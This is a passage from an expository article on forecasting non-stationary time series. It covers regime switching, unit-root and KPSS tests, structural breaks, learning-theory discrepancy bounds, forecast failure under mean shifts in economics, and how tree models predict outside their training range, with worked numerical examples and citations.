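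Stock markets have gone through a similar but much weaker reversal. *Indexing and stock market serial dependence around the world* (2018) examines 20 major indexes in 15 countries. Until the 1990s, a rise in an index tended to be followed by another rise. Since the 2000s, the dependence has been negative. The paper links the change to the growing popularity of products that trade a whole index at once, such as futures and exchange-traded funds. Correlations between successive returns are small, so using the old rule adds far less forecast error here than in the example, but its forecasts now tend to have the wrong sign.

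Liu and Lehrmann tested neural forecasters on simulated series with changing dependence. In one series, they redrew the coefficient φ from −0.5 and 0.5 with equal probability every 100 steps, and the shocks had variance 1. The models received the previous 200 values, which was enough data to estimate the current φ. Over ten-step horizons, forecasts from the true process had an MSE of 1.2, and four versions of existing models scored 1.3. Always predicting zero should score about the same as those models, because the variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. The gap between the true process and existing models was much wider for four interdependent series whose coefficients changed every 250 steps. The true process scored 2.8 and existing neural models 8.3 or more, while a model designed to track such changes scored 4.5.

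### Covariate shift, concept drift and conditional stationarity

The joint distribution of a window is the product of the distribution of the lookback and the distribution of the horizon given the lookback. Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the answer given the input does not. In concept drift, the distribution of the answer given the input changes. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses a narrower definition of concept drift that also requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same, and notes that forecasting researchers have studied concept drift less than covariate shift.

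Concept drift is harder for a fixed rule to handle. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) points out that the same input then requires different predictions at different times, which causes problems in both training and use. If half the training windows come from the process with φ = 0.9 and half from the process with φ = −0.9, the best rule based on the last value alone is to predict zero.

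Replacing a sensor can cause covariate shift or concept drift, depending on whether the same sensor also measures the value being forecast. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration as causes of covariate shift, and outside interventions and regime changes as causes of concept drift. The sensor example fits if the inputs and the target come from different instruments, but when a series is forecast from its own past, a new sensor changes both. In the temperature process with m = 15 and φ = 0.6, the expected reading after an 18 is 16.8. If a new thermometer adds 3 degrees to every reading, m becomes 18 and the expected reading after an 18 is now 18, which is concept drift because the same input has a different expected output.

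The value being forecast today becomes part of tomorrow's lookback window. In an AR(1) with φ between −1 and 1, the distribution of the next value given the last one determines the long-run distribution of all the values, so there can be no lasting change in the distribution of the inputs unless that conditional distribution changes too.

Every strongly stationary process is also conditionally stationary, because a fixed joint distribution fixes the distribution of the next value given the lookback. Many non-stationary processes are conditionally stationary too. The statistician Shalizi's notes *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011) give two examples that are easy to forecast: a periodic series, and an ergodic Markov chain that starts far from its long-run distribution, like the AR(1) that starts at 18. Shalizi suggests that forecasting needs only conditional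 stationarity.

Whether a process is conditionally stationary can depend on the length of the lookback. In the series that repeats 0, −1, 0, 1 forever, a 0 is followed by −1 on some dates and by 1 on others, so the series is not conditionally stationary with a lookback of one value. With a lookback of two values it is, because (1, 0) is always followed by −1 and (−1, 0) by 1. Forecasters of seasonal series can use a long lookback for the same reason, or take the day of the week or the time of year as an extra input.

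| Process | Distribution of the lookback | Distribution of the next value given the lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk from a known start | Spreads out over time | Same at every date |
| AR(1) that starts at 18 | Changes, then settles | Same at every date |
| Fixed yearly season | Repeats every year | Same if the inputs reveal the time of year |
| Steady trend | Changes | Changes, but a fixed rule comes close |
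| Variance that depends on the date | Changes | Same mean, different spread |
| Mean shift | Changes | Changes |
| φ goes from 0.9 to −0.9, lookback of one value | Same at every date | Changes |

With a steady trend, the mean of the next value is a + bt whatever the past shocks were, so the conditional distribution depends on the date. But a fixed rule can still forecast well by averaging the last L values and adding b(L + 1)/2, which is how far the trend has risen since the middle of the lookback. The error is the next shock minus the average of the last L shocks, and its variance is σ²(1 + 1/L) at every date. For a lookback of 96, that is only about 1% more than the smallest possible variance, σ². The rule works as long as the slope b stays the same.

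The last row is exact only for a lookback of one value. A longer lookback contains neighbouring values, whose correlation has changed sign, so a forecaster could in principle detect the reversal from its inputs.

RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research group, uses the term "joint non-stationarity" for processes such as the random walk, which are non-stationary even though their conditional distribution never changes. The group believes that changes in the conditional distribution are the most common and important kind of non-stationarity in capital markets, where participants react to each other and to outside news.

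If the conditional distribution can change in any way, no method can guarantee good forecasts. Shalizi imagines an adversary who waits until the forecaster has established a trend line and then reverses the trend. The reversal is consistent with all the earlier data. The forecaster must either assume limits on how the process can change or aim for something weaker than accuracy, such as low regret. A forecaster has low regret when its total loss is not much larger than that of the best rule in some fixed set.

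### Regime switching

A forecaster can also face a distribution shift when the process is strongly stationary. Suppose a hidden switch sets φ to 0.9 or −0.9 and flips with probability 0.001 at each step, so a regime lasts 1,000 steps on average. If the two regimes are equally likely at the start and the first value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then windows of any given length have the same distribution at every date. The process is therefore strongly stationary, and it is also ergodic.

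If a forecaster is trained on 500 values, the probability that the switch never flips in the record is 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or about 61%. In that case the record may contain only φ = 0.9, and the forecaster learns to multiply the last value by 0.9. Over the long run the process spends half its time in each regime, so this rule's average MSE is (0.19 + 3.43)/2 = 1.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The rule does worse because the record was too short to contain both regimes, even though the law of the process never changed.

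A record of 100,000 values would contain about 100 flips. From these, a forecaster with a lookback of 20 values could learn to recognise the regime from the signs of neighbouring values and switch rules soon after each flip. More data would not help in the same way if φ had changed permanently, because no earlier record would contain the new regime. A record with one flip looks the same in both cases, and whether the old regime will return depends on what caused the change.

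Pasula's oil regimes come from a model of this type, in which a hidden Markov chain moves between three levels of volatility. Pasula chose three using statistical criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters. Two of the price series were daily, and Pasula converted them to weekly because the regimes alternated so often that the results seemed unrealistic. When four learning algorithms received the regime labels as extra inputs, their errors fell for every oil and every horizon. But the labels came from smoothed probabilities, which use later prices as well as earlier ones, so the gain may be larger than any forecaster could have achieved at the time.

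### Testing for a unit root

There is no general test for stationarity, but statisticians have tests for a unit root in particular. The most common is the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, or ADF. It starts from an AR(1) and subtracts the previous value from both sides:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = c + δxₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where δ = φ − 1.

In a random walk, δ is 0 and the current value doesn't help predict the next change. In a stationary AR(1), δ is negative because high values tend to be followed by falls and low values by rises. The test estimates δ by least squares and divides it by its standard error. The null hypothesis is that the series has a unit root, and the test rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. "Augmented" means the equation also includes several past changes, to account for longer dependence.

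The ratio doesn't follow a normal distribution when there is a unit root, so statisticians find its thresholds by simulating random walks. *Nonstationarity I* gives a threshold of −2.86 for a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a unit root, compared with −1.64 for a normal distribution. If the equation includes a linear trend, the threshold is −3.41.

The ten temperatures from April give nine pairs of a value and the change that followed it. Without past changes in the equation, the estimate of δ is −0.73 with a standard error of 0.30, so the ratio is −2.46. The test can't reject a unit root at this ratio, because the correct threshold is stricter than the one from the normal distribution, especially with so few values. With the normal threshold, the test would have rejected it.

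Because the unit root is the null hypothesis, a test does not reject it when the data are uninformative. *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root* (Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, 1990) suggested that this might explain why economists kept finding unit roots in economic series. The KPSS test, named after these three and Shin, therefore makes stationarity the null hypothesis.

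The KPSS test, as described in *kpsstest* (Kagalwala, 2022), models a series as a constant or a trend, plus a random walk, plus stationary noise. The null hypothesis is that the random walk has zero variance. The test subtracts the mean or the fitted trend and keeps a running sum Sₜ of the deviations. Positive and negative deviations soon cancel if the series stays around its mean, but the running sum becomes large if the series wanders and stays on one side for a long time. The test statistic is the sum of the Sₜ², divided by T² and by an estimate of the noise variance that allows for correlation. At the 5% level, the test rejects stationarity around a constant if the statistic exceeds about 0.46, and stationarity around a trend if it exceeds about 0.15.

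For the ten temperatures, the running sums of deviations from 15 are −3, −3, −4, −6, −5, −2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 100, and dividing by 10² gives 1. The variance of the temperatures is 3, so the KPSS statistic is 0.33 without correcting for autocorrelation. The KPSS test can't reject stationarity and the ADF test can't reject a unit root, so ten values are not enough to decide between the two.

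Software guides often draw stronger conclusions from such results than the tests support. *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)*, a tutorial for the popular Python library statsmodels, recommends running both tests. Its rules would classify the temperatures as trend-stationary because neither test rejected its null hypothesis. The tutorial's example is the yearly number of sunspots from 1700 to 2008. The ADF statistic is −2.84, just short of the −2.87 needed to reject its null hypothesis, and the KPSS statistic is 0.67, well above its threshold of 0.463. By the tutorial's own rules, both results indicate non-stationarity, but it says that the tests disagree and concludes that the series is trend-stationary. It then takes differences between successive years and calls the resulting series strictly stationary, which neither test can establish.

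The result of a stationarity test can also depend on whether the series is tested around a constant or a trend. Kagalwala tests the logarithm of West German investment over 92 quarters. The test firmly rejects stationarity around a constant, with a statistic of 2.34, but doesn't reject it around a trend, where the statistic is 0.107.

Dickey–Fuller tests also often fail to distinguish a unit root from a φ slightly below 1. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) finds an ADF statistic of −1.37 for the level of a broad American bond index, far above the −2.86 threshold for rejecting a unit root. It concludes that the test strongly supports a unit root, but a failure to reject is consistent with a unit root without being strong support by itself. The index's very slowly fading correlations also suggest a unit root.

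### A single break can pass for a unit root

A shift in the mean can make a series look as if its shocks persist when they don't. Suppose the values are independent with variance 1, and the mean rises by 6 halfway through the record. The first half then averages 3 below the overall mean and the second half 3 above it, which adds 9 to the variance, for a total of 10. Neighbouring values are nearly always in the same half, so their covariance is about 9 and their correlation about 0.9. An AR(1) model fitted to the whole record would therefore have φ near 0.9, even though past values don't help predict later ones within either half.

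Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that when a series fluctuates around a trend with one break, the standard tests can't reject a unit root, even with unlimited data. Perron developed tests that allow for a break and applied them to 14 American economic series in which earlier research had mostly found unit roots. When the tests allowed for a sudden change of level at the crash of 1929, they rejected a unit root in 11 of the series. They also rejected one in post-war output when they allowed the slope of the trend to change at the oil price shock of 1973.

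If output has a unit root, every recession permanently lowers the best forecast of future output. If output is instead stationary around a broken trend, it should return to that trend after an ordinary recession, and only the shocks of 1929 and 1973 had lasting effects.

Perron's conclusion depends on treating those two events as coming from outside the process. Zivot and Andrews dispute that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. This matters because a random walk often contains a stretch that looks like a break, so anyone who chooses the date after seeing the data will tend to find one. The hydrologists faced the same problem with steps in river records. Whether or not the assumption holds, a forecaster trained in 1928 could not have included the 1929 break.

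### Non-stationarity in machine-learning research

The ADF test checks for a unit root, and a series can change its behaviour in many other ways without having one. Machine-learning papers nevertheless often use the ADF statistic as a scale of non-stationarity. *DBCM* (2026), for example, reports −1.90 for a standard dataset of exchange rates and −26.68 for one of weather measurements, and describes the weather data as relatively stable. But *Perceive, Route and Modulate* (2026) measures how much calm and turbulent stretches alternate, and ranks the same weather data among the least stable datasets. The ADF test also rejected a unit root in Pasula's oil series, with p-values below 10⁻²³, even though the series have three regimes.

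The scale can be misleading when φ reverses. In a record of 1,000 values with the switch in the middle, the positive and negative correlations roughly cancel, so the fitted φ is close to 0. Then δ is about −1 with a standard error of about 0.03, which gives a simple Dickey–Fuller statistic of around −30. The series would therefore count as more stable than Weather. The statistic also becomes more negative as a stationary record gets longer, so it isn't a fair way to compare datasets of different lengths.

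Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) argue in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* that recent papers often treat non-stationarity too narrowly, as a synonym for distribution shift (a change in mean or variance, or the presence of a trend). In classical statistics, non-stationarity also includes unit roots, which need not produce an obvious shift within any one window. Choi and colleagues call the first kind distributional and the second temporal, and studied how both appear inside pretrained forecasters.

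Such a model converts each window into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The researchers generated windows of 128 values from an AR(1) with mean 0.5, φ = 0.6 and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.06. They left some windows unchanged. In others, they changed the mean or the shock variance halfway through, or added a linear trend across the whole window. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the type of window from the embedding alone. For comparison, two other classifiers used ordinary statistics such as the mean, quantiles and standard deviation, and one also used the slope and the correlations at short lags.

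The table gives macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the four types. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.25.

| Input to the classifier | Full-strength shifts | 25% strength | 12% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos2 embedding | 0.924 | 0.680 | 0.396 |
| MOMENT embedding | 0.891 | 0.620 | 0.373 |
| TOTEM embedding | 0.741 | 0.436 | 0.268 |
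| Summary statistics | 0.959 | 0.501 | 0.323 |
| Summary statistics, slope and correlations | 0.975 | 0.617 | 0.384 |

At full strength, the mean moved by 2.7 to 8 standard deviations of the series, and ordinary statistics were enough to identify the shifts. At 12% strength, it moved by less than one standard deviation, and every method struggled to identify them. In TOTEM's embeddings, weak mean shifts looked like no shift, while the embeddings of Chronos2 and MOMENT still separated out changes in variance.

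Chronos2 did best on the weaker shifts, and its lead grew with longer windows. For shifts at 25% strength in windows of 512 values, it scored 0.891, against 0.757 for the fuller set of statistics. This is only limited evidence that pretrained models detect shifts better than classical methods, because neither set of statistics compares the first half of the window with the second, which is the obvious way to look for a change in the middle. Both sets describe the window as a whole.

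For temporal non-stationarity, Choi and colleagues varied φ from 0.3 to 1.1 and used linear regression to predict it from the embeddings. Chronos2's embeddings explained 96% of the variation in φ, MOMENT's 93% and TOTEM's 66%, compared with 91% for the fuller set of statistics. The embeddings changed smoothly as φ increased, with no jump at φ = 1.

Choi and colleagues see this as a gap between the classical definition and the way these models represent time series. But a jump would have been surprising, because 128 values are too few to reliably tell φ = 0.99 from a random walk, and the best next-step forecasts for the two are nearly the same. Moving φ from 0.9 to −0.9 changes that forecast far more, although both values are well inside the stationary range.

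That reversal is neither distributional nor temporal non-stationarity as Choi and colleagues define them, because individual values keep the same distribution and there is no unit root before or after it. Their experiments varied φ between windows but never within one.

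## Why learning from past windows needs a stable law

The standard argument that a low loss on past windows leads to a low loss on future ones has three premises.

1. Training picks the rule with the lowest average loss on past windows.
2. The series is stationary and ergodic, and training chooses from a limited class of rules. On a long enough record, every rule's average past loss is then close to its expected loss.
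3. The next window has the same law as the past ones, so each rule's expected loss on it is also the same.

Suppose the record is long enough that every rule's past loss is within 0.1 of its expected loss. The chosen rule's past loss is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most 0.1 above the best rule's expected loss. The chosen rule's expected loss on new windows can be another 0.1 higher, so it is at most 0.2 above the best rule's. Past and expected loss must be close for all rules at once, because training selects a rule for its low past loss, which may be low by luck.

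### What fails without each premise

Neural-network training rarely finds the exact minimum, but the argument still mostly holds. Past loss is close to expected loss for whichever rule training finds, so a poor rule will have a high past loss.

An unlimited class of rules is riskier because it includes rules that memorize the training data. For example, if the series is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, a rule can store every training lookback with its answer and forecast 0 for any other lookback. Its training loss is 0, but its loss on new windows is 1 because the exact values never recur, even though the law has not changed.

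The usual measure of the size of a class of yes-or-no rules is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the last value is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule answers yes to the lower of two values and no to the higher. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, cite a theorem that a finite VC dimension is enough for the averages to converge for any ergodic process. A guarantee for a record of a given length also needs a limit on how slowly dependence fades.

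*Position* (2026) states such a guarantee for series whose law converges to a stationary one. The expected loss under that limiting law is at most the average past loss plus two terms, one for the size of the class and one for sampling error. If values 100 steps apart are nearly independent, these two terms are about as large for 10,000 values as for 100 independent examples. The AR(1) that starts at 18 meets the convergence condition, so this part of the argument doesn't need strict stationarity.

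Without a stable law, a forecasting rule can fail even when it is chosen from a small class and fitted to a long record. The temperature rule fitted in April had one parameter, but a million April days of data would still have left its level wrong for July.

### Learning the process that produced the record

Ergodicity matters less than the argument implies if we judge a forecaster by its loss on the record we have rather than its expected loss over all possible records. Suppose a process draws its level once, 10 or 20 with equal probability, and then adds independent noise with variance 1. It is stationary but not ergodic. On a record with level 10, the rule "forecast 10" has a squared-error loss of about 1. Its expected loss over all possible records is (1 + 101)/2 = 51, but we could not learn this from the one record, however long it was.

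Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that the learner should care about the long-run average loss under the ergodic process that produced the record, not about the 51, because future values will continue the same record. They prove that if some number of observations is enough for every ergodic component of a mixture, the same number is enough for the mixture. The proof is short. If the chance of failure is at most 5% for every component, it is at most 5% overall. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) prove a related result in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*. In most periods, a Bayesian forecaster's predictions from finite histories come arbitrarily close to those the forecaster would make if the true component were known.

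Shalizi and Kontorovich's theorem concerns the average loss over the indefinite future. Someone who must act on tomorrow's forecast needs the expected loss on the next window, given everything observed so far. Shalizi and Kontorovich consider this expected loss a perpetually moving target, but the main theory of non-stationary forecasting uses it.

### The discrepancy bound

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop both stationarity and the requirement that dependence fade. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

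expected loss on the next window ≤ Σ qₜ × (loss on window t) + disc(q) + 2α + M‖q‖√(2 log(N/δ)).

- The qₜ are weights on the T past windows. Ordinary training gives each window the weight 1/T.
- disc(q) is the discrepancy. For each rule, take its expected loss on the next window minus the weighted average of its expected losses on past windows, where each expectation uses only what came before that window. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all rules in the class.
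- The last two terms measure complexity. N is roughly the number of rules needed to imitate every rule's losses to within α, M is the largest possible loss, and ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

With equal weights on 10,000 windows, ‖q‖ is 0.01. Using only the latest 100 windows raises it to 0.1 and makes the last term ten times larger. Dropping old windows therefore helps only if it reduces the discrepancy by more than the last term increases.

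The discrepancy depends on the candidate rules as well as on the series. Suppose a random walk has shocks with variance 1 and the loss has no cap M. If every candidate rule is "the last value plus c", the error is the next shock minus c. The expected squared error is then 1 + c² at every date, so the discrepancy is zero even though the walk is non-stationary. If the candidates are instead "a times the last value", the expected squared error is 1 + (1 − a)²x², where x is the last value. If the walk stayed near 0 in training and is now at 50, the expected squared error of the rule with a = 0.9 has risen from about 1 to 26.

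Weak stationarity is enough for some classes of rules. Kuznetsov and Mariet show that with linear rules and squared error, a version of the discrepancy is zero for weakly stationary series, because means and covariances then determine every rule's expected loss. The rule 2x² − 1 failed on the process cos(tU) because that rule is not linear.

Kuznetsov and Mariet also bound the loss of a single network trained on many series. The complexity term shrinks as the number of series grows, but the discrepancy remains, so pooling more series doesn't help if they all change after training.

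### Why data alone cannot give the discrepancy

The discrepancy includes the expected loss on the next, unobserved window, so Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy into two parts. The first compares the latest s windows with the weighted past, and the forecaster can estimate it from the record. The second compares the next window with the latest s, and the forecaster has to assume it is small.

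That assumption is reasonable if the law drifts slowly. If the law moves by at most γ per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, the unobserved part is at most Mγ(s + 1)/2. With γ = 0.001 and s = 100, that is about 5% of the largest possible loss. Some such assumption is unavoidable. According to a result by Barve and Long, cited by Kuznetsov and Mohri, steady drift in independent data leaves yes-or-no prediction with an error that no method can remove and that grows with the cube root of γ.

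A sudden jump between today and tomorrow violates the assumption, but past data can't show it. The part of the discrepancy we can estimate stays near zero while the true discrepancy is large.

Kuznetsov and Mariet offer a measure that we can compute from the inputs without knowing the future answers. But the inequality that links it to the discrepancy also contains the future loss of some rule in the class, so the inequality is useful only if we assume that at least one rule does well both before and after the change.

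The discrepancy can also be large when the best rule hasn't changed. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) consider pure noise with mean zero and a variance that rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps. With equal weights on all earlier dates, the discrepancy at the end is about 1.7. Forecasting 0 is still the best rule, because the extra noise adds the same amount to every rule's loss. Brock and Nagler propose measuring "oracle drift" instead, defined as today's loss from the best rule for the past minus today's loss from the best rule for today. Here it is zero, so there is no reason to discard old data. Oracle drift doesn't measure how large the errors will be, though, so anyone who needs to know that should still worry about the higher variance.

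### When the inputs change but the rule does not

Under conditional stationarity, the third premise can fail without harm if the forecaster has learned the correct rule for every possible input. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026), which presents a neural forecaster for non-stationary series, assumes a fixed relationship between input and output in its theoretical guarantee and calls this assumption standard.

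But a learned rule is often accurate only over the range of its training inputs. Suppose the value to forecast is x² plus noise, where x is an outside input, and the candidate rules are straight lines. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, the best line is x − 1/6, and its mean squared distance from the true curve is 0.006. If x later moves to between 1 and 2, that distance rises to 1.34. The best line is now 3x − 13/6, even though the value is still x² plus noise.

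*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) gives an error bound with separate terms for conditional shift and covariate shift. The conditional shift term measures how far the correct rule has moved and is zero in this example. The covariate shift term measures how much a change of inputs can alter the average squared gap between a candidate rule and the correct one, and is at least 1.33 here.

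### The adversary and regret

If the law may change in any way, any forecaster can be wrong at every step. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the earlier ones. An adversary can run the program and make each digit the opposite of its prediction. If the program predicts 0, 1, 1, 0, the sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1.

Because the forecasting program is fixed, the adversary can work out the whole sequence in advance, and a process that produces that sequence with certainty is a valid stochastic process. Choosing predictions by coin toss helps the forecaster only a little. An adversary who knows the program's probabilities but not the result of the next toss can always choose the digit the program is less likely to predict, so the forecaster will still be wrong at least half the time on average.

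The usual reply is to aim for low regret, as *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* suggests, meaning few more errors than the best rule in a fixed set. A standard method starts with N simple rules of equal weight. After each digit, it multiplies the weight of every wrong rule by a fixed factor below 1, then predicts the next digit by picking a rule at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable factor, its expected number of errors over T digits exceeds the best rule's by at most √(T ln N / 2), whatever the sequence.

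With the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" and 10,000 digits, the limit is 59 more errors than the better rule makes. That margin is small, but the better rule can itself be wrong often. If the sequence has 5,000 0s followed by 5,000 1s, each rule is wrong 5,000 times, so the guarantee allows 5,059 errors.

A larger set of rules gives a better standard. There are 20,000 rules that predict one digit throughout or switch once at some date. One of them makes no errors on this sequence, and the limit on extra errors rises only to 223. But on a sequence that keeps switching, every rule in this set may do badly, and the guarantee then allows the method to do badly too. The guarantee also requires the forecaster to update its weights after every digit, as online methods do, so it does not cover a forecaster with frozen parameters.

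### A mean shift, worked through

The AR(1) shows how much a milder change worsens forecasts. Let φ = 0.6 and the shock variance be 1. A forecaster that has learned the process exactly predicts m + φʰ(x − m) for h steps ahead, where x is the last value.

Now the mean rises from m to m + D. The correct forecast becomes m + D + φʰ(x − m − D), so the old rule is too low by (1 − φʰ)D. If D = 5, the bias is 2 at one step, 3.2 at two steps and almost 5 at ten steps. The one-step MSE rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5, and the ten-step MSE rises from 1.56 to 26.3. The errors don't shrink with time, because the rule's forecasts still revert to the old mean.

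The last-value rule does not use the mean, so its one-step MSE is 1.25 before the shift and returns to 1.25 once the series has settled around its new level. Another remedy, which economists call intercept correction, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In this example it removes the bias but doubles the variance.

| One-step forecast | Old rule | Last value | Old rule plus its latest error |
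|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| First value after it | 5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Second value | 5 | 2.69 | 2 |
| Third value | 5 | 1.77 | 2 |
| Once settled | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |

All three methods miss the first value after the shift, since nothing in the record predicts it. They differ in how long the same error persists.

The last-value rule is the old rule with m replaced by the last value. As an estimate of the level, the last value has a mean squared error (MSE) equal to the variance of the series, 1.5625. After the shift, the old m has a squared error of D². Once the series has settled, the last-value rule therefore has the lower MSE at every horizon whenever D is larger than the series' standard deviation of 1.25. Instance normalisation also takes the level from the lookback instead of from the training data.

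### Forecast failure in economics

The economists Hendry, Clements and Castle have argued for decades that unexpected changes in long-run means cause most systematic forecast failures in economics. Clements and Hendry (2010) call these shifts "the key culprit" in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a wrong model isn't enough to make forecasts fail. Their example is a stationary variable that depends on several inputs, each measured from its own mean. A model that omits some of these inputs fits less well, but its forecasts are unbiased because the omitted terms average zero. The forecasts are about as accurate after the fitting period as they were within it.

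A change in the mean of the variable being forecast biases even a perfect model's forecasts. If the coefficients on the inputs change but all the means stay the same, the errors grow but still average zero. Castle and colleagues say the same of changes in the inputs' means, but this is true only if the forecaster re-centres the inputs on their new means.

Most standard economic models are vulnerable to distribution shifts because their forecasts return to a built-in equilibrium level or ratio. The AR(1) is the simplest example. When the equilibrium shifts, the forecasts keep returning to the old one, however large the shift.

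Castle and colleagues tested this on British output in the recession that began in 2008. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for 14 quarters. Errors in the table are in percentage points, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too high.

| Method | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression plus its latest error | −0.10 | 0.98 |
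| Last value | −0.11 | 1.61 |
| Vector autoregression (growth, inflation and interest rates) | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same model in differenced form | −0.02 | 1.14 |

The last-value rule removed nearly all the bias but was barely more accurate than the autoregression. Fitted models that the researchers had adjusted to follow the latest data gave the best results. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that differencing increases error variance and that some of these adjustments reduce to simple rules that are often hard to outperform.

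Unemployment, by contrast, showed no clear shift in its mean, rising only from 5.5% to 8% while output fell by 6%. For 2009 to 2014, the best unadjusted model had a root mean squared error of 0.79 percentage points, compared with 1.00 for repeating the last value and between 1.10 and 1.37 for models with the latest error added. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the level did shift, the adaptive methods were more accurate. With six forecasts in each period, the rankings are uncertain, but they fit the theory that adaptive methods help when the level shifts and are less accurate when it doesn't.

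Whether mean shifts are the main cause of forecast failure depends partly on what counts as failure. Clements and Hendry focus mainly on runs of errors with the same sign, which a change in the mean produces almost by definition. But when φ went from 0.9 to −0.9 in the earlier example, the MSE rose eighteenfold while the errors still averaged zero. Clements and Hendry write that changes of this kind can be hard to detect and need not noticeably affect accuracy. That may be true of economic data, where such complete reversals seem rare, but it is not true in general.

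A rise in variance can also look like forecast failure. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) points out that tests based on squared error can detect changes in variance, and that a detected breakdown doesn't necessarily mean the model needs changing. In Brock and Nagler's example, such a test could signal a breakdown even though the rule was still the best available.

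Researchers also disagree about whether the means really shift. Hendry and Pretis argue in *All Change!* that forecast failure would be rare in a stationary process, so repeated failures confirm that many series are non-stationary. But a stationary process can also produce repeated failures, as the regime-switching example showed. A stationary process with long memory can do so too, because its dependence fades so slowly that it may spend decades above or below its mean. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* warns that breaks make true long memory hard to distinguish from spurious long memory.

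As in the hydrologists' dispute, the distinction matters mainly over long horizons, because a stationary series eventually returns to its old mean, while a series whose mean has shifted does not.

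## What models predict outside the training range

A mean shift or a trend can move a series outside the range of values in the forecaster's training data. The forecaster still makes predictions there, but no training examples constrain them, so they depend largely on the type of model.

Leaving the training range is different from non-stationarity. If φ changes sign, a forecaster's predictions can be badly wrong even if every value stays inside the training range. A stationary series can also leave that range, as when a weather station in a stable climate records a new high.

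### How often a series leaves its range

If 1,000 training values and one new value are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the new value has a 2/1,001 chance, or about 0.2%, of falling outside the training range. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because each of the 1,001 values is equally likely to be the largest and equally likely to be the smallest, and the new value is outside the range only if it is one or the other. In a test period of another 1,000 values, about two will fall outside on average.

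A random walk leaves its training range far more often. For a long walk, we can use Brownian motion as a continuous approximation. Suppose the training period has n steps, each shock has variance 1, and we look at the walk u steps after training ends.

1. Seen backwards from the last training value, the training period is also a random walk. The distance from the last value up to the training maximum is the highest point that this backward walk reaches. Once a walk reaches a level a, it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of reaching a is twice the chance of finishing above a. The distance therefore has the same distribution as √n|Z₁|, where Z₁ is a standard normal variable.
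2. The walk's movement after training is √u Z₂, where Z₂ is another standard normal variable, independent of Z₁. The new value exceeds the training maximum if √u Z₂ > √n|Z₁|.
3. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The inequality holds in a wedge with angle 2 arctan√(u/n), so its probability is that angle divided by 2π. Falling below the training minimum is equally likely, which makes the total probability of being outside (2/π) arctan√(u/n).
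4. The average of arctan√(u/n) as u runs from 0 to n is π/2 − 1. Over a test period as long as the training period, the walk therefore spends an average of 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of its time outside the range.

The probability rises quickly at first, reaching 6% when u is 1% of n, and is 50% at the end of the test period.

A series with a steady trend eventually leaves its training range and does not return. The M4 forecasting competition included 23,000 yearly series, many with trends. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) reports that the test values lay outside the historical range in about 76% of these series, although the forecast horizon was only six years.

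### Trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree forecasts averages of training outcomes, so it can't predict a value above the largest outcome or below the smallest. A random forest averages many trees and has the same limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) uses corn yields as an example: a forest can never forecast a record harvest, even if yields have been rising for years. Nearest-neighbour forecasters are also limited this way because they average the outcomes that followed the most similar training lookbacks.

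Once an input is far enough outside the training range, moving it further in the same direction doesn't change which outermost group a decision tree puts it in or which nearest neighbours it has, so the forecast stays constant. Boosted trees, which add up corrections from many small trees, can predict values slightly outside the range of past outcomes, but their forecasts are also constant beyond the last split.

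Martínez and Frías measured forecast errors on the yearly M4 series as a multiple of the last-value rule's average one-step error on the training data. Plain regression trees scored 7.90. When they subtracted each lookback's mean from its inputs and target, the score fell to 3.39, slightly better than the 3.44 of exponential smoothing, a classical method.

Trees can also forecast values outside the training range if they output the parameters of a forecasting model, such as an autoregression, instead of the forecast itself. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses this approach. The parameters stay within the range learned in training, but the forecasts calculated from them can fall outside the range of the training data.

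### Neural networks

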